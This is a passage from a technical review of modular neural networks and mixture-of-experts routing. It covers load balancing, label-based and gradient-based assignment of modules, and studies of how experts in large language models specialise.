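When the network runs one module, the advantage over REINFORCE is modest, about 4 to 11 points of perplexity. The advantage over noisy top-k, the method of Shazeer and colleagues, is much larger but harder to interpret. Noisy top-k did far worse than a network with one fixed module, which suggests that its training failed in this setting. Kirsch and colleagues don't mention using the balancing penalties that had improved noisy top-k in the original work.

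On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the modular network picked two of ten modules in each of five layers. It fitted the training images better than an ordinary network but was no more accurate on new ones. Kirsch and colleagues found that the router had overfitted to specific features. A more constrained router reduced this overfitting considerably. The method prevented collapse here but not overfitting, which is the other side of the flexibility dilemma.

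### Rewarding clear and balanced choices

Rossigneux and Haroun train image modules with an objective that rewards both even use of the modules and clear choices among them. Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules (SCM), divides a layer's neurons into K groups and has no separate router. Each group's energy E is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. The energies serve as scores, which the usual formula converts into routing weights q.

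The network keeps the group with the highest energy and sets the others to zero, both during and after training. In addition to the classification loss, training minimises a multiple of

(average of H(q) over the images) − H(average of q over the images)

where H is entropy, the measure of how evenly the weights are spread. Lowering the first term makes the choice for each image clearer, and raising the entropy in the second makes overall use more even. In the example with additions and multiplications, this objective and the load-balancing loss have these values:

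| Router with two modules | Load-balancing loss / α | Entropy objective |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to module 1, weight 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Weights of 0.5 on both modules for every example | 1 | 0 |
| Each task to its own module, weight 0.9 | 1 | −0.37 |
| Split by an irrelevant feature, weight 0.9 | 1 | −0.37 |

The entropy objective therefore favours a clear division of inputs among modules over an uncertain one, which the load-balancing loss does not. But a useful division and an irrelevant one can have the same entropy value, so the classification loss has to favour the useful one.

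Rossigneux and Haroun tested SCM on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Their network had three hidden layers, fc1 to fc3, on top of a small image encoder. With four modules in fc2, the mutual information between class and selected module was 0.649 out of a maximum of ln 4 = 1.386, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network. Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, mutual information rose from 0.114 to 0.493 with no loss of accuracy.

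The ordinary network is an easy baseline for mutual information. It has no modules, so the experimenters divided its neurons into four arbitrary blocks and treated the most active block as the selected module. A network with a learned router and a load-balancing loss is a fairer comparison. The next table compares the two methods with different numbers of modules in fc2. The effective number of modules is the exponential of the selection entropy. It equals the actual number when all modules are selected equally often.

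| Modules | Accuracy, learned router | Accuracy, SCM | Mutual information, learned router | Mutual information, SCM | Effective modules, learned router | Effective modules, SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.6% | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 3.25 | 3.97 |
| 8 | 55.5% | 57.8% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 6.45 | 7.83 |
| 16 | 51.0% | 56.8% | 0.90 | 1.30 | 14.34 | 15.52 |

With four modules, the differences in accuracy and mutual information are hardly larger than the variation between runs. With 16, SCM is 5.8 points more accurate and its modules carry clearly more information about the class. The learned router's accuracy falls quickly as modules are added. Mittal and colleagues similarly found that specialisation got worse with more modules. It isn't clear how much of the drop in accuracy better tuning of the router would prevent.

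The version of SCM above adds a second form of competition, in which modules compete for neurons. Each neuron can belong partly to several modules, and training adjusts how widely each module spreads within a fixed total. Compared with the basic version, where all modules have the same number of neurons, this raised mutual information from 0.41 to 0.64 with four modules and from 1.15 to 1.30 with 16, but hardly changed accuracy with four or eight.

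The divisions are also not entirely due to chance. Rossigneux and Haroun found that 28% of the class pairs that shared a module in a four-module network also shared one in a separately trained eight-module network, compared with 14% for random assignments. The figure would have been about 48% if the larger network had split each of four equal modules exactly in half, so the finer division partly follows the coarser one.

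The results carried over to two other image networks, where accuracy stayed within one point of the ordinary versions. But all the experiments used image classification and routed only a few layers. Even use of the modules may also be the wrong goal. If one task made up most of the data, the objective could split that task between modules.

### What happens when a module is missing

Mutual information shows which module an image selects, but not whether the network needs that module for the image's class. To test this, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that its images selected most often. They then removed one module at a time and compared the accuracy lost on that module's classes with the accuracy lost on all other classes. The networks had four modules in both fc2 and fc3. The clustered network is a comparison model trained with a penalty on connections between groups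 of neurons.

| Network and layer | Loss on own classes (points) | Loss on other classes (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCM, fc2 | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary, fc2 | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Clustered, fc2 | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| SCM, fc3 | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Ordinary, fc3 | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Clustered, fc3 | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |

In fc2, the gap is almost the same for SCM as for the ordinary network, so this test gives no real evidence that SCM made the modules more specialised there. The ordinary network has a gap because the test assigns each class to the block of neurons that responds to it most strongly, so removing that block removes much of the signal for the class. SCM's gap should therefore be compared with the ordinary network's gap rather than with zero.

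In fc3, the gap is 18.15 points with SCM and 6.77 in the ordinary network, which is much better evidence of specialisation. These figures come from one training run per network, so small differences mean little.

In an SCM network with the same settings, the two layers rank in the opposite order by mutual information, which was 0.615 in fc2 and 0.307 in fc3. A module's selection can therefore reveal a lot about an image's class even if the module is not especially important for classifying it.

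The test is also harder to interpret because SCM runs one module per layer. If an image's usual module is missing and isn't replaced, the layer outputs only zeros and the network can't classify the image. If another module takes over, the accuracy loss partly measures how good the replacement is. The paper doesn't specify which happened.

A separate experiment shows why training has to run one module at a time. Rossigneux and Haroun trained control networks with the same objective but kept all the modules active. The energies came to depend on the image's class, but the modules also came to rely on each other, so the networks did much worse when only the top module ran. Networks trained with one active module per layer also did worse when all the modules ran. With SCM in fc2 and fc3, their accuracy fell from 59.4% to 36.2%.

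### Penalising connections between groups of neurons

The clustered network in these comparisons uses a method from Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They wanted to split an ordinary network into parts that people could study separately, so their method has no router and every part processes every input. They divide the neurons on both sides of a layer's weights into k clusters and calculate the share of squared weight that stays within a cluster:

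C = (sum of W² within clusters) / (sum of all W²)

C is 1 when no weights connect different clusters, and about 1/k for a random division into k clusters. When Golechha and colleagues looked for two clusters in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division they found had a C of 0.6, not much above the random value of 0.5. They then assigned neurons arbitrarily to four clusters and trained networks with a reward for high C. On simple tasks, this could separate the clusters almost completely without hurting performance.

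The separated clusters did not have more distinct roles than arbitrary groups of neurons in ordinary networks. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, a language model trained on chemistry questions, neither version specialised much by question type, and the clustered version was less accurate. For about 80% of the examples in GPT-2, an older language model, no single cluster could make the right prediction by itself.

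The penalty did make the computation for each class more compact. Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that a CIFAR-10 network didn't need for a given class and counted the rest. On average, the ordinary network needed 61% more parameters than the clustered one. Connections between clusters made up less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, too few to explain the difference, so training must also have rearranged the computation within the clusters. This could make the network easier to analyse, but Golechha and colleagues conclude that the clusters lacked the interpretability benefits they had expected. They suggest that the clusters may have specialised in smaller subtasks than the ones they tested.

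Rossigneux and Haroun's results on ImageNet-100 fit this only partly. The clustered network's mutual information was 0.049, hardly higher than the ordinary network's 0.036, but it had the largest gap of all in fc2 when they removed modules. Removing one of its modules lowered accuracy by 67 points on the three classes assigned to it and by only 12 points on the others. Mutual information may have missed this module's distinct role because it is calculated from only the most active cluster, while every cluster in this network contributes to the answer. The classes were also divided very unevenly, with 69 of the 100 assigned to one cluster in fc2 and 86 to one in fc3. The penalty rewards separation but not even use, so one cluster can still receive most of the classes.

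## Labels and fixed assignments as supervision

A designer who has labels for the data can decide in advance which module learns from which examples. If every picture of a fish trains module 4, those pictures can't go to another module that happened to start out slightly better. The feedback loop behind collapse never starts, and the network needs neither exploration nor a load-balancing loss. Routing networks with task labels and neural module networks with layout labels usually still had to train a router or layout predictor. If the assignment is completely fixed, training can't correct a bad division of the data.

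### A fixed preference for one module

Wang and Lei (2026), in *SpecDrop*, tested a very simple version of this idea. Their network has K parallel modules, and each category of data has one assigned module. For any example, the assigned module gets a weight of p_a and every other module gets a smaller weight p_i. The network adds up the weighted outputs and divides by the total weight:

S = p_a + (K − 1)·p_i

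The router has no parameters to train. On CIFAR-100, Wang and Lei used 20 modules, one for each of the dataset's broad categories. With p_a = 0.7 and p_i = 0.3, S is 0.7 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.4, so the assigned module has a weight of 0.7/6.4 = 0.109 and each of the others has 0.3/6.4 = 0.047.

This is a mild preference, since the other 19 modules together have 89% of the weight. The weights also scale the gradients, so if every category produces gradients of the same size, a module gets 10.9% of its training signal from its own category, compared with 5% under equal weights. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the weights started equal and moved gradually to these values during training.

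All the networks in the table have about 1.7 million parameters.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | 74.5% |
| 20 modules with equal weights | 63.1% |
| 20 modules, only the assigned one active | 57.7% |
| 20 modules, SpecDrop weights | 79.2% |

The network with equal weights does badly because dividing the parameters among 20 modules makes each one very narrow. Strict assignment uses the same labels as SpecDrop but does even worse, because each narrow module learns from only a twentieth of the images, with no contribution from the others.

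Strict assignment works much better with a shared module that runs on every image. In separate tests with such a module, accuracy was 77.0% with strict assignment, 77.4% with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and 62.0% with equal weights. The exact strength of the preference therefore matters little if the network can learn what the categories have in common.

On the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, Wang and Lei used 46 broad categories and added a shared module. SpecDrop reached 79.9%, compared with 76.4% for a monolithic network and 73.4% for the same modules with equal weights. The best learned router they tested reached 76.7%.

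### How much the label explains

These comparisons are uneven because only SpecDrop and the strictly assigned network received the category label, which on CIFAR-100 narrows the possible answers from 100 classes to five. The routing networks that Rosenbaum and colleagues trained with task labels had the same advantage.

Wang and Lei therefore ran a control in which every network got the label. After training, they discarded each network's outputs outside the labelled category and took the best remaining answer.

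| Network | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, restricted to the category | ImageNet | ImageNet, restricted to the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 74.3% | 85.2% | 76.4% | 83.7% |
| Modules with equal weights | 63.1% | 78.5% | 73.4% | 81.4% |
| SpecDrop | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 81.0% |

(The monolithic figure for CIFAR-100 differs slightly from the earlier one because they had to retrain one of the networks.)

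Given the same label, the monolithic network is the most accurate on both datasets, by six points on CIFAR-100. It also needed no labels during training. The comparison with the equal-weights network isolates the effect of routing. When that network also receives the label, SpecDrop's lead over it shrinks from 16 points to less than one on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet a lead of 6.5 points becomes a deficit of about half a point. The label therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

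On CIFAR-100, SpecDrop gained nothing from the restriction because it had already learned to stay within the labelled category. Only one of its 30,000 test predictions fell outside the category, compared with 16.3% of the monolithic network's predictions.

Another test shows that high accuracy doesn't require sensible categories. Wang and Lei numbered the 100 classes and gave each module every twentieth class, so most groups contained five unrelated things. Accuracy rose to 93.4%. Each label still left five possible answers, but unrelated classes are easier to tell apart than similar ones, such as five kinds of fish. Wang and Lei describe this test as deliberately leaky and don't present it as a usable method.

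Unlike a restricted monolithic network, a routed network has modules that can be removed or inspected. To measure this modular structure, Wang and Lei removed one module at a time and checked which removal hurt each category most. On ImageNet, removing the assigned module hurt most for all 46 categories. With equal weights, removing the matching module hurt most for only 3% of categories, about the same as chance. On CIFAR-100, the figure for SpecDrop was 68%, but many categories had ties, and the figure ranges from 55% to 93% depending on how ties are counted.

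Shuffling which category went to which module changed accuracy by only half a point. This is weak evidence about the choice of categories, because the modules start out alike and each has one category, so shuffling only renames the modules.

SpecDrop also needs the label at inference. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is about 0.79 times the label accuracy, because a wrong label almost always leads to a wrong answer. Accuracy is 71.3% when 90.5% of the labels are correct, and 4.0% when the labels are random. SpecDrop beats the monolithic network only if at least 92% to 94% of the labels are correct.

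If no label is available, another network could predict it. Wang and Lei took the category from the monolithic network's own answer, which gave the right category 83.8% of the time. With these predicted labels, SpecDrop reached 69.3% accuracy, so a user would run two networks and get a worse result than from the monolithic network alone. SpecDrop with predicted labels also did worse than the monolithic network on ImageNet, where it reached 74.3%.

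### Labels that don't fit the data

SpecDrop did not help on language tasks. Wang and Lei trained small language models on text from seven sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, with one module per source and a shared module. Perplexity was 45.4 with SpecDrop, 45.3 with the same modules weighted equally and 44.8 with a monolithic model. The modules had specialised, since removing a source's own module hurt performance on that source the most in 94% of cases, but this didn't improve the predictions. In a second experiment, they added modules for 20 groups of tasks to an existing language model, Llama 3.2. The score for overlap with reference answers was 0.511 with SpecDrop and 0.509 with equal weights, a difference well within the variation between runs.

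Their explanation is that routing helps only if each training example clearly belongs to one category. A photograph in these datasets has one category, but a passage from a web crawl can contain recipes, news and source code. When they grouped the text by meaning into seven clusters, 56% of the 512-token passages spanned at least two clusters.

Mixed passages may be part of the reason, but the experiments can't establish it. If they were, routing might be expected to help more on purer passages, but Wang and Lei found no correlation. They suggest that the mixing does its harm during training, across the whole dataset. The masking control points to a simpler explanation. In the image experiments, the label rules out most of the possible answers, while knowing that a passage comes from Wikipedia rules out hardly any next words. The image and language tasks therefore differ both in how clean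 the labels are and in how much they narrow the answer. An experiment could separate these two factors by using a clean label that is unrelated to the answer, such as which camera took the photograph.

### One expert per domain

In the language experiment, one comparison model sent each passage only to the expert for its source and did especially badly, with a perplexity of 53.3. Wang and Lei had made each expert about a seventh as wide as the monolithic model's layer to keep the total number of parameters equal.

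The original version of this design had full-sized experts. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on eight kinds of text, such as court opinions, medical papers, product reviews and Reddit comments. They replaced every feed-forward layer (the part of a language model that processes each token separately) with eight experts, and the document's source determined which one ran. All the text shared the remaining layers. The model did as much computation per token as a monolithic one but had four to five times as many parameters.

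They also gave a monolithic control model the same labels, using an extra token at the start of the text to indicate the source. The table shows perplexity on new text from the eight sources for two model sizes.

| Model | 125 million parameters per token | 1.3 billion parameters per token |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 20.6 | 13.8 |
| Monolithic, equal amounts of each source | 19.9 | 13.6 |
| Monolithic, equal amounts and source token | 19.2 | 13.4 |
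| One expert per source, chosen by label | 18.4 | 13.8 |
| One expert per source, mixed | 17.8 | 13.4 |

Separate experts clearly helped the small model. At the larger size, choosing the expert by label worked worse than giving a monolithic model the text's source as input, even though the modular model had 7 billion parameters in total. Larger monolithic models are apparently better than smaller ones at handling different kinds of text without separate modules.

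The average also combines gains on some sources with losses on others. In the larger model, perplexity fell from 14.0 to 12.6 on product reviews and from 13.5 to 12.2 on computer science papers, but rose from 13.8 to 14.6 on general web text and from 28.4 to 30.6 on Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the increases to these last two sources being broad and overlapping with the others, so their experts lose useful training data when each source is kept separate.

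The last row of the table shows a way to soften the division after training. The weight of expert j is proportional to

p(text so far | j) · p(j)

where the first factor is the probability that the model assigns to the text when it uses expert j, and p(j) is an initial estimate of how common that kind of text is. Suppose a passage is four times as probable under the medical expert as under the news expert. If both kinds of text are equally common and the other experts fit badly, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. This brought perplexity on Reddit down to 28.1, slightly better than the monolithic model.

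The formula also removes the need for a label at inference, but computing the probabilities requires running the model with several experts. In the larger model, the best single expert had a perplexity of 21.1 on eight kinds of text missing from training, and the mixture had 17.0. A monolithic model trained on equal amounts of each source had 17.1.

In the small model, removing a domain's expert raised average perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of a model that had never trained on it. Most of what the model had learned about each domain was therefore in its expert. Gururangan and colleagues don't claim that removal makes a model forget everything about a domain, because the shared layers had still learned from all the domains.

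Later systems even train the experts separately. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each dataset owner trains an expert on their own data without sharing that data. A router based on information about each domain then connects the experts, with no joint training. Adding these experts to one trained on public data gave an average relative improvement of 41%. The combined model also outperformed a standard mixture of experts trained with the same amount of computation and access to all the data.

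*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies a similar method to models that have already had their general training. It trains a separate expert for each domain, then adds a light round of router training. With models of 7 billion parameters, this method outperformed a monolithic model and an earlier merging method. It also lets developers upgrade one expert without retraining the rest. Because the experts learn their domains before a router chooses between them, no expert loses training examples to another during that stage.

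### Assigning the gradients instead of the inputs

A designer can also let every module process every example and control only which ones learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with masks on the gradients. If a is the output of a layer and m is a mask of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The result always equals a, so the mask has no effect on the network's answer. It only blocks learning wherever m is zero.

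Suppose a network adds the outputs of modules A and B. Each outputs 0.5, and the right answer is 2. The squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1, and its gradient with respect to either output is −2, so ordinary training would raise both. If a mask multiplies the gradient by 1 for A and 0 for B, only A learns from the example, but B still contributes its 0.5 to the answer.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. Masks restricted the gradients from digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and those from 5–9 to the other 16, and a penalty discouraged large values. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the images from the second half alone. It succeeded with 5–9 but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Training a code on only one set of digits doesn't normally produce this separation, because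 both sets consist of similar strokes and the code works well for the other set too.

The same technique can train a router. Cloud and colleagues built an agent with two experts that moves around a small grid and can reach either a diamond or a ghost. Most attempts had no label showing which of the two the agent had reached. When there was a label, training updated only the matching expert and taught the router to choose it. Otherwise, training updated the whole network as usual. After training, they used only the diamond expert. With labels for 5% of the target squares, the agent did about as well as the comparison methods did with six times as many. The task is tiny, but it shows that a few labels can establish a division between experts that also holds for unlabelled data.

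### When some labels are missing

Gradient routing works much better with missing labels than assigning one expert to each domain, because every module stays active. Cloud and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tried to confine what the models learned from stories that mention forests or trees to a separate group of neurons, which they later deleted. If this works, deleting the neurons should make the model worse at forest stories.

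They labelled only some of the forest stories and treated the rest as ordinary ones. With strict domain experts, deleting the forest expert then made the model better at forest stories, because the general expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories. With gradient routing, deletion left the model worse at forest stories than one trained from scratch without the labelled ones. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data they routed. When every forest story had a label, leaving those stories out of training was more reliable.

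Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation absorption. Training on labelled forest stories creates useful features in the forest neurons. These neurons also respond to unlabelled forest stories and reduce the error on them, so the rest of the network has less to learn from those stories. This resembles the feedback loop behind collapse, except that the labels determine which part of the network gets the early advantage, and on which data.

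Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report more direct evidence in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models on stories in English and Spanish and reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. With no masks applied, Spanish text produced larger relative updates in the Spanish part of a trained model than in the rest. But in the rest of the network, updates from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish, so the size of the updates can't fully explain the separation.

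They also measured how much Spanish the network learned outside the part meant for it. When 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, the rest of the network learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. In their largest model, with 64 million parameters, this share stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

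English and Spanish are easy to tell apart, so Shilov and colleagues also tried to isolate biology in Wikipedia, using topic labels from an automatic classifier. For any given level of general performance, their model performed worse on biology after deletion than models trained without the biology articles. Reaching the same general performance as ordinary training took about 5% more computation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to reinforcement learning, using an imperfect detector to determine which added parameters each example updates.

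### Leaving room for shared learning

The largest test so far combines gradient routing with domain modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each layer has a large core that always runs, and small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from one of these domains always trains that domain's module. It also trains the core with a probability the designer sets, which was 50% in the main experiment. A higher probability lets the core learn more from the domain but makes the separation less complete.

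The core matters most when some domains are rare. Each of the four domains had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. Roland and colleagues left strict domain experts out of their main comparison because each expert would have to relearn basic language structure from its small share of the data. The original experiment with eight sources avoided this problem by training every expert on the same amount of text.

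Separation was measured as the share of its training that an ordinary model needs to match the modular model on a domain whose module is switched off. With half the labels missing, this share was 60%. It was 85% for models trained without the labelled domain text, so those models had learned much more from the unlabelled domain text. The core and its modules also kept working when all four modules were on, although training had never run more than one at a time. This shows that the modules don't interfere with each other, but not that they can together solve a problem that needs two of them, which systematic generalisation would require.

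No choice of settings can cleanly separate subjects that depend on the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues point out that some capabilities overlap so much that removing one may unavoidably damage another. Falke and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in their eight-language experiment, because every language uses digits and punctuation.

Labels also fix the categories before anyone knows whether they are the right ones. *EMO* (2026) argues that domain labels can be ambiguous, are hard to obtain for a whole training set, introduce human biases and make the model difficult to apply to new domains. It instead uses document boundaries, which come with the data. The router first picks a pool of experts for each document, then routes every token in the document to experts from that pool. Since most documents stay within one domain, the experts in a pool tend to specialise together.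 A document that mixes subjects can still use several experts, so this method assumes less about the data than assigning each source to a single module does. But the router has to learn which pool to choose, so collapse becomes possible again.

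## Specialisation of experts in large language models

Developers of large language models use load balancing to keep their experts in use, but this does not ensure that the experts specialise. Studies from 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about whether they do, partly because an expert can specialise in either a type of word or a subject.

Suppose function words such as "the" and "of" make up 40% of both medical and legal texts. If expert 1 handles all the function words and expert 2 handles everything else, each expert handles the same share of the medical text as of the legal text. A researcher who sorts the text by subject will therefore find no specialisation, although sorting it by type of word would show perfect specialisation.

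Ordinary training seems to favour specialisation by type of word. *EMO* trained a standard mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer as a baseline. It sorted tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 groups according to the router's probabilities, then had an AI tool describe each group. Typical descriptions were "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles", and tokens from a single document fell into many different groups. The model also used its experts similarly across subjects. Among 24 subjects, most pairs had a similarity in expert use above 0.6, where 1 means identical use.

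The balancing itself may limit specialisation by subject. After their eight-language experiment, Falke and colleagues trained three models of 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, balancing the load over 4, 16 or 64 sequences at a time. Each model used its experts almost equally, but balancing over more sequences gave lower errors, with the largest gains on specialised text such as scientific papers and mathematics. This suggests that the experts had become more distinct, although the researchers measured specialisation directly only in their small models.

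### A standing committee of generalists

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a few generalist experts do much of the work in every subject. They call this group a standing committee. They looked for it in three open models, two from 2024 (OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and one from 2025 (Qwen3), using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that they sorted into nine subject areas. For each question, they recorded the router's weights for all the experts at the last token. They then identified the committee in each layer as follows:

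1. Average each expert's weight over the questions in a subject area, and rank the experts.
2. Keep the experts that rank among the top k in at least eight of the nine areas, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token.
3. Drop any expert that another one beats on both average rank and consistency of rank across the areas.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Experts run per token | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight |
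|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6, plus 2 that always run | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% |

The ranges cover all the routed layers of each model. The four committee members in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite had 70.5% of the weight, whereas any four experts would have 6.25% if the model used them all evenly. The models also used nearly the same experts for different subjects. In OLMoE, pairs of subject areas shared an average of about 7.5 of their top eight experts.

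Wang and colleagues tested whether the committee matters by suppressing its experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, and rescaling the remaining weights. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when they suppressed the experts in layer 2, to 9% for layer 10 and to 3% for layer 26. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%.

These effects are large for so few experts (the committee in layer 10 has only one member), but the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare them with the effects of removing random experts or experts used equally often. The damage also seems to go beyond a loss of knowledge. With the committee in layer 26 suppressed, the model attempted 62% of the questions and got only about one in twenty of those right. Guessing among four options would get 25% right, so many of the wrong answers were probably garbled.

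The bigger problem is that the test measures routing at a single position. If every question ends with the same word, such as "Answer:", the router receives a similar input whatever the subject. OLMoE was trained with a load-balancing loss, yet one expert in its first layer has 21.5% of the weight in this test, compared with an even share of 1.6%. The balancing makes it unlikely that an expert has that much weight on all text, so the concentration probably depends on the position or the format.

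Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found small committees, with 12% to 66% of the routing weight, so the concentration isn't limited to exam questions. However, most of the members differed from those found with exam questions. Of the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, six had no committee member in common and the other eight had only one. Membership also depended on how many experts the model ran per token. When they reduced this number from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained. The committee therefore seems to stay the same across subjects within one format, but not across all text.

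In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to the same experts across several subjects, while technical terms went to many different experts. This matches the results of the *EMO* baseline. An expert for function words is used across subjects but is still specialised in a type of word.

### One expert with several unrelated specialisms

An expert can also specialise in several narrow, unrelated things. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls this superposed specialisation. One of its examples is an expert that handles both instructions to C and C++ compilers and words for herbs and spices. Another handles medical conditions and electronic components.

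They give two reasons to expect such combinations. The first is that text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to cover several. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. The second is that load balancing spreads each subject over many experts when a batch contains only a few subjects.

Researchers tested whether each expert has one coherent subject by using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal state as a small number of active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features would all be in the same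 cluster if it had one coherent subject, and would occupy about 16.6 clusters if they were a random selection. The average was 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Experts therefore cover many subjects, but their features are more closely related than a random selection would be.

Lasy and colleagues also used the features to explain the routing. For each expert, they chose 45 features whose removal would most affect whether the router selected it. They collected passages in which each feature was active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it didn't. One language model summarised the differences in a description of the expert. A second language model used the description to predict whether the expert had processed any of the highlighted tokens in each of 100 new passages. The expert had done so in 15 of them.

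| Basis of the prediction | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description based on features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The descriptions are informative but far from complete. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, the second model found about ten of the 15 passages that the expert had processed (64%) and wrongly included about eleven others, so 47% of its yes answers were correct. A description based on whole passages, without the features, scored 0.42, so the features account for part of the improvement.

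An expert that often runs on one subject may still process mostly other text. Suppose Spanish makes up 1% of the text, and an expert is ten times as likely to run on a Spanish token as on any other token. Spanish then accounts for only about 9% of the tokens it processes. Lasy and colleagues make this point about studies that have found experts for particular languages or tasks. Such studies show that an expert contributes to Spanish, but not that it is used only for Spanish.

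*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found more coherent experts in a Qwen3 model with 128 experts per layer. For each of four experts in one layer, a language model judged that between 59% and 87% of the sampled features belonged to a single theme. One of these themes was JavaScript web programming. Two other experts in the layer handled punctuation, and two handled garbled characters from encoding errors. Four experts out of 128 are too few to show how common such coherence is. A layer with 128 experts can also divide topics more finely than one with 32, as in gpt-oss-20b, or 64, as in OLMoE, which could explain part of the difference.

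*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) supports a position between these two, that an expert can be used more for one domain without being exclusive to it. It identified individual neurons that matter for particular domains and found that most experts contain such neurons for several domains. Experts with a disproportionate number of a domain's neurons received a share of that domain's routing 3.65 to 26.01 percentage points higher than their share of routing from other domains.

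### Learned, frozen and random routing

If the division of work among experts matters, a model should get worse when a random router replaces the learned one. The result depends on the type of replacement. A frozen random router has random weights that never change, so it sends similar tokens to the same experts throughout training. A hashed router uses a fixed rule based on, for example, a token's identity or its position in the text. A fully random router picks experts at random each time it routes a token.

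Two controlled comparisons from April 2026 used small models trained from scratch with different routers. The figures are perplexities on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Router | Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing* | Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26.7 | 33.9 |
| Frozen random | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| Hashed by position | – | 36.0 |
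| Fully random | 34.6 | – |
| No routing (monolithic) | 33.6 | 34.5 |

Mohamud and colleagues used eight experts per layer and ran two per token. A frozen router did almost as well as a learned one, but fully random routing did worse than a monolithic model, even though each routed model did more computation by running two full-sized experts per token. Training used no load-balancing loss, and the learned router distributed tokens very unevenly. On average, the busiest expert in a layer received 45% of the tokens, compared with an even share of 12.5%.

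Ternovtsii and Bilak used 1,024 experts per layer, each with a single hidden unit, and ran 12 per token. Frozen and hashed routing hurt performance more in this setup, and both did worse than a monolithic model with the same computation per token. A standard learned router with more parameters did better than the monolithic model, scoring 32.8. The frozen and hashed results come from one run each, but the gaps are several times larger than the usual variation between runs.

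These results show that a model can do well without training the router's weights, but not that the experts lack distinct roles. A frozen router still gives each expert a consistent kind of input, so the expert can specialise in it. The layers below can also learn to adjust a token's representation so that it reaches a useful expert. Only fully random routing prevents specialisation, because every expert receives the same mixture of tokens, and it performed by far the worst of the options Mohamud and colleagues tested.

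*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021) permanently assigned each word in the vocabulary to one of 32 experts. On Reddit comments, the model reached a perplexity of 23.65, slightly better than the 23.84 of a learned router. The fixed assignment made the experts perfectly specialised by word but took no account of the subject. The comparison suggests that, at least in that model, the learned router's division of the text was no more useful than a division by word.

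Experts can also have similar roles in models treated as interchangeable in the routing comparison. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared models trained from different random starts and found that the words promoted by the models' experts overlapped far more than expected by chance, although the experts' weights were unrelated. The companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), reports that raising the scores of selected experts could steer the output towards a chosen kind of content, such as geography, under two learned routers.

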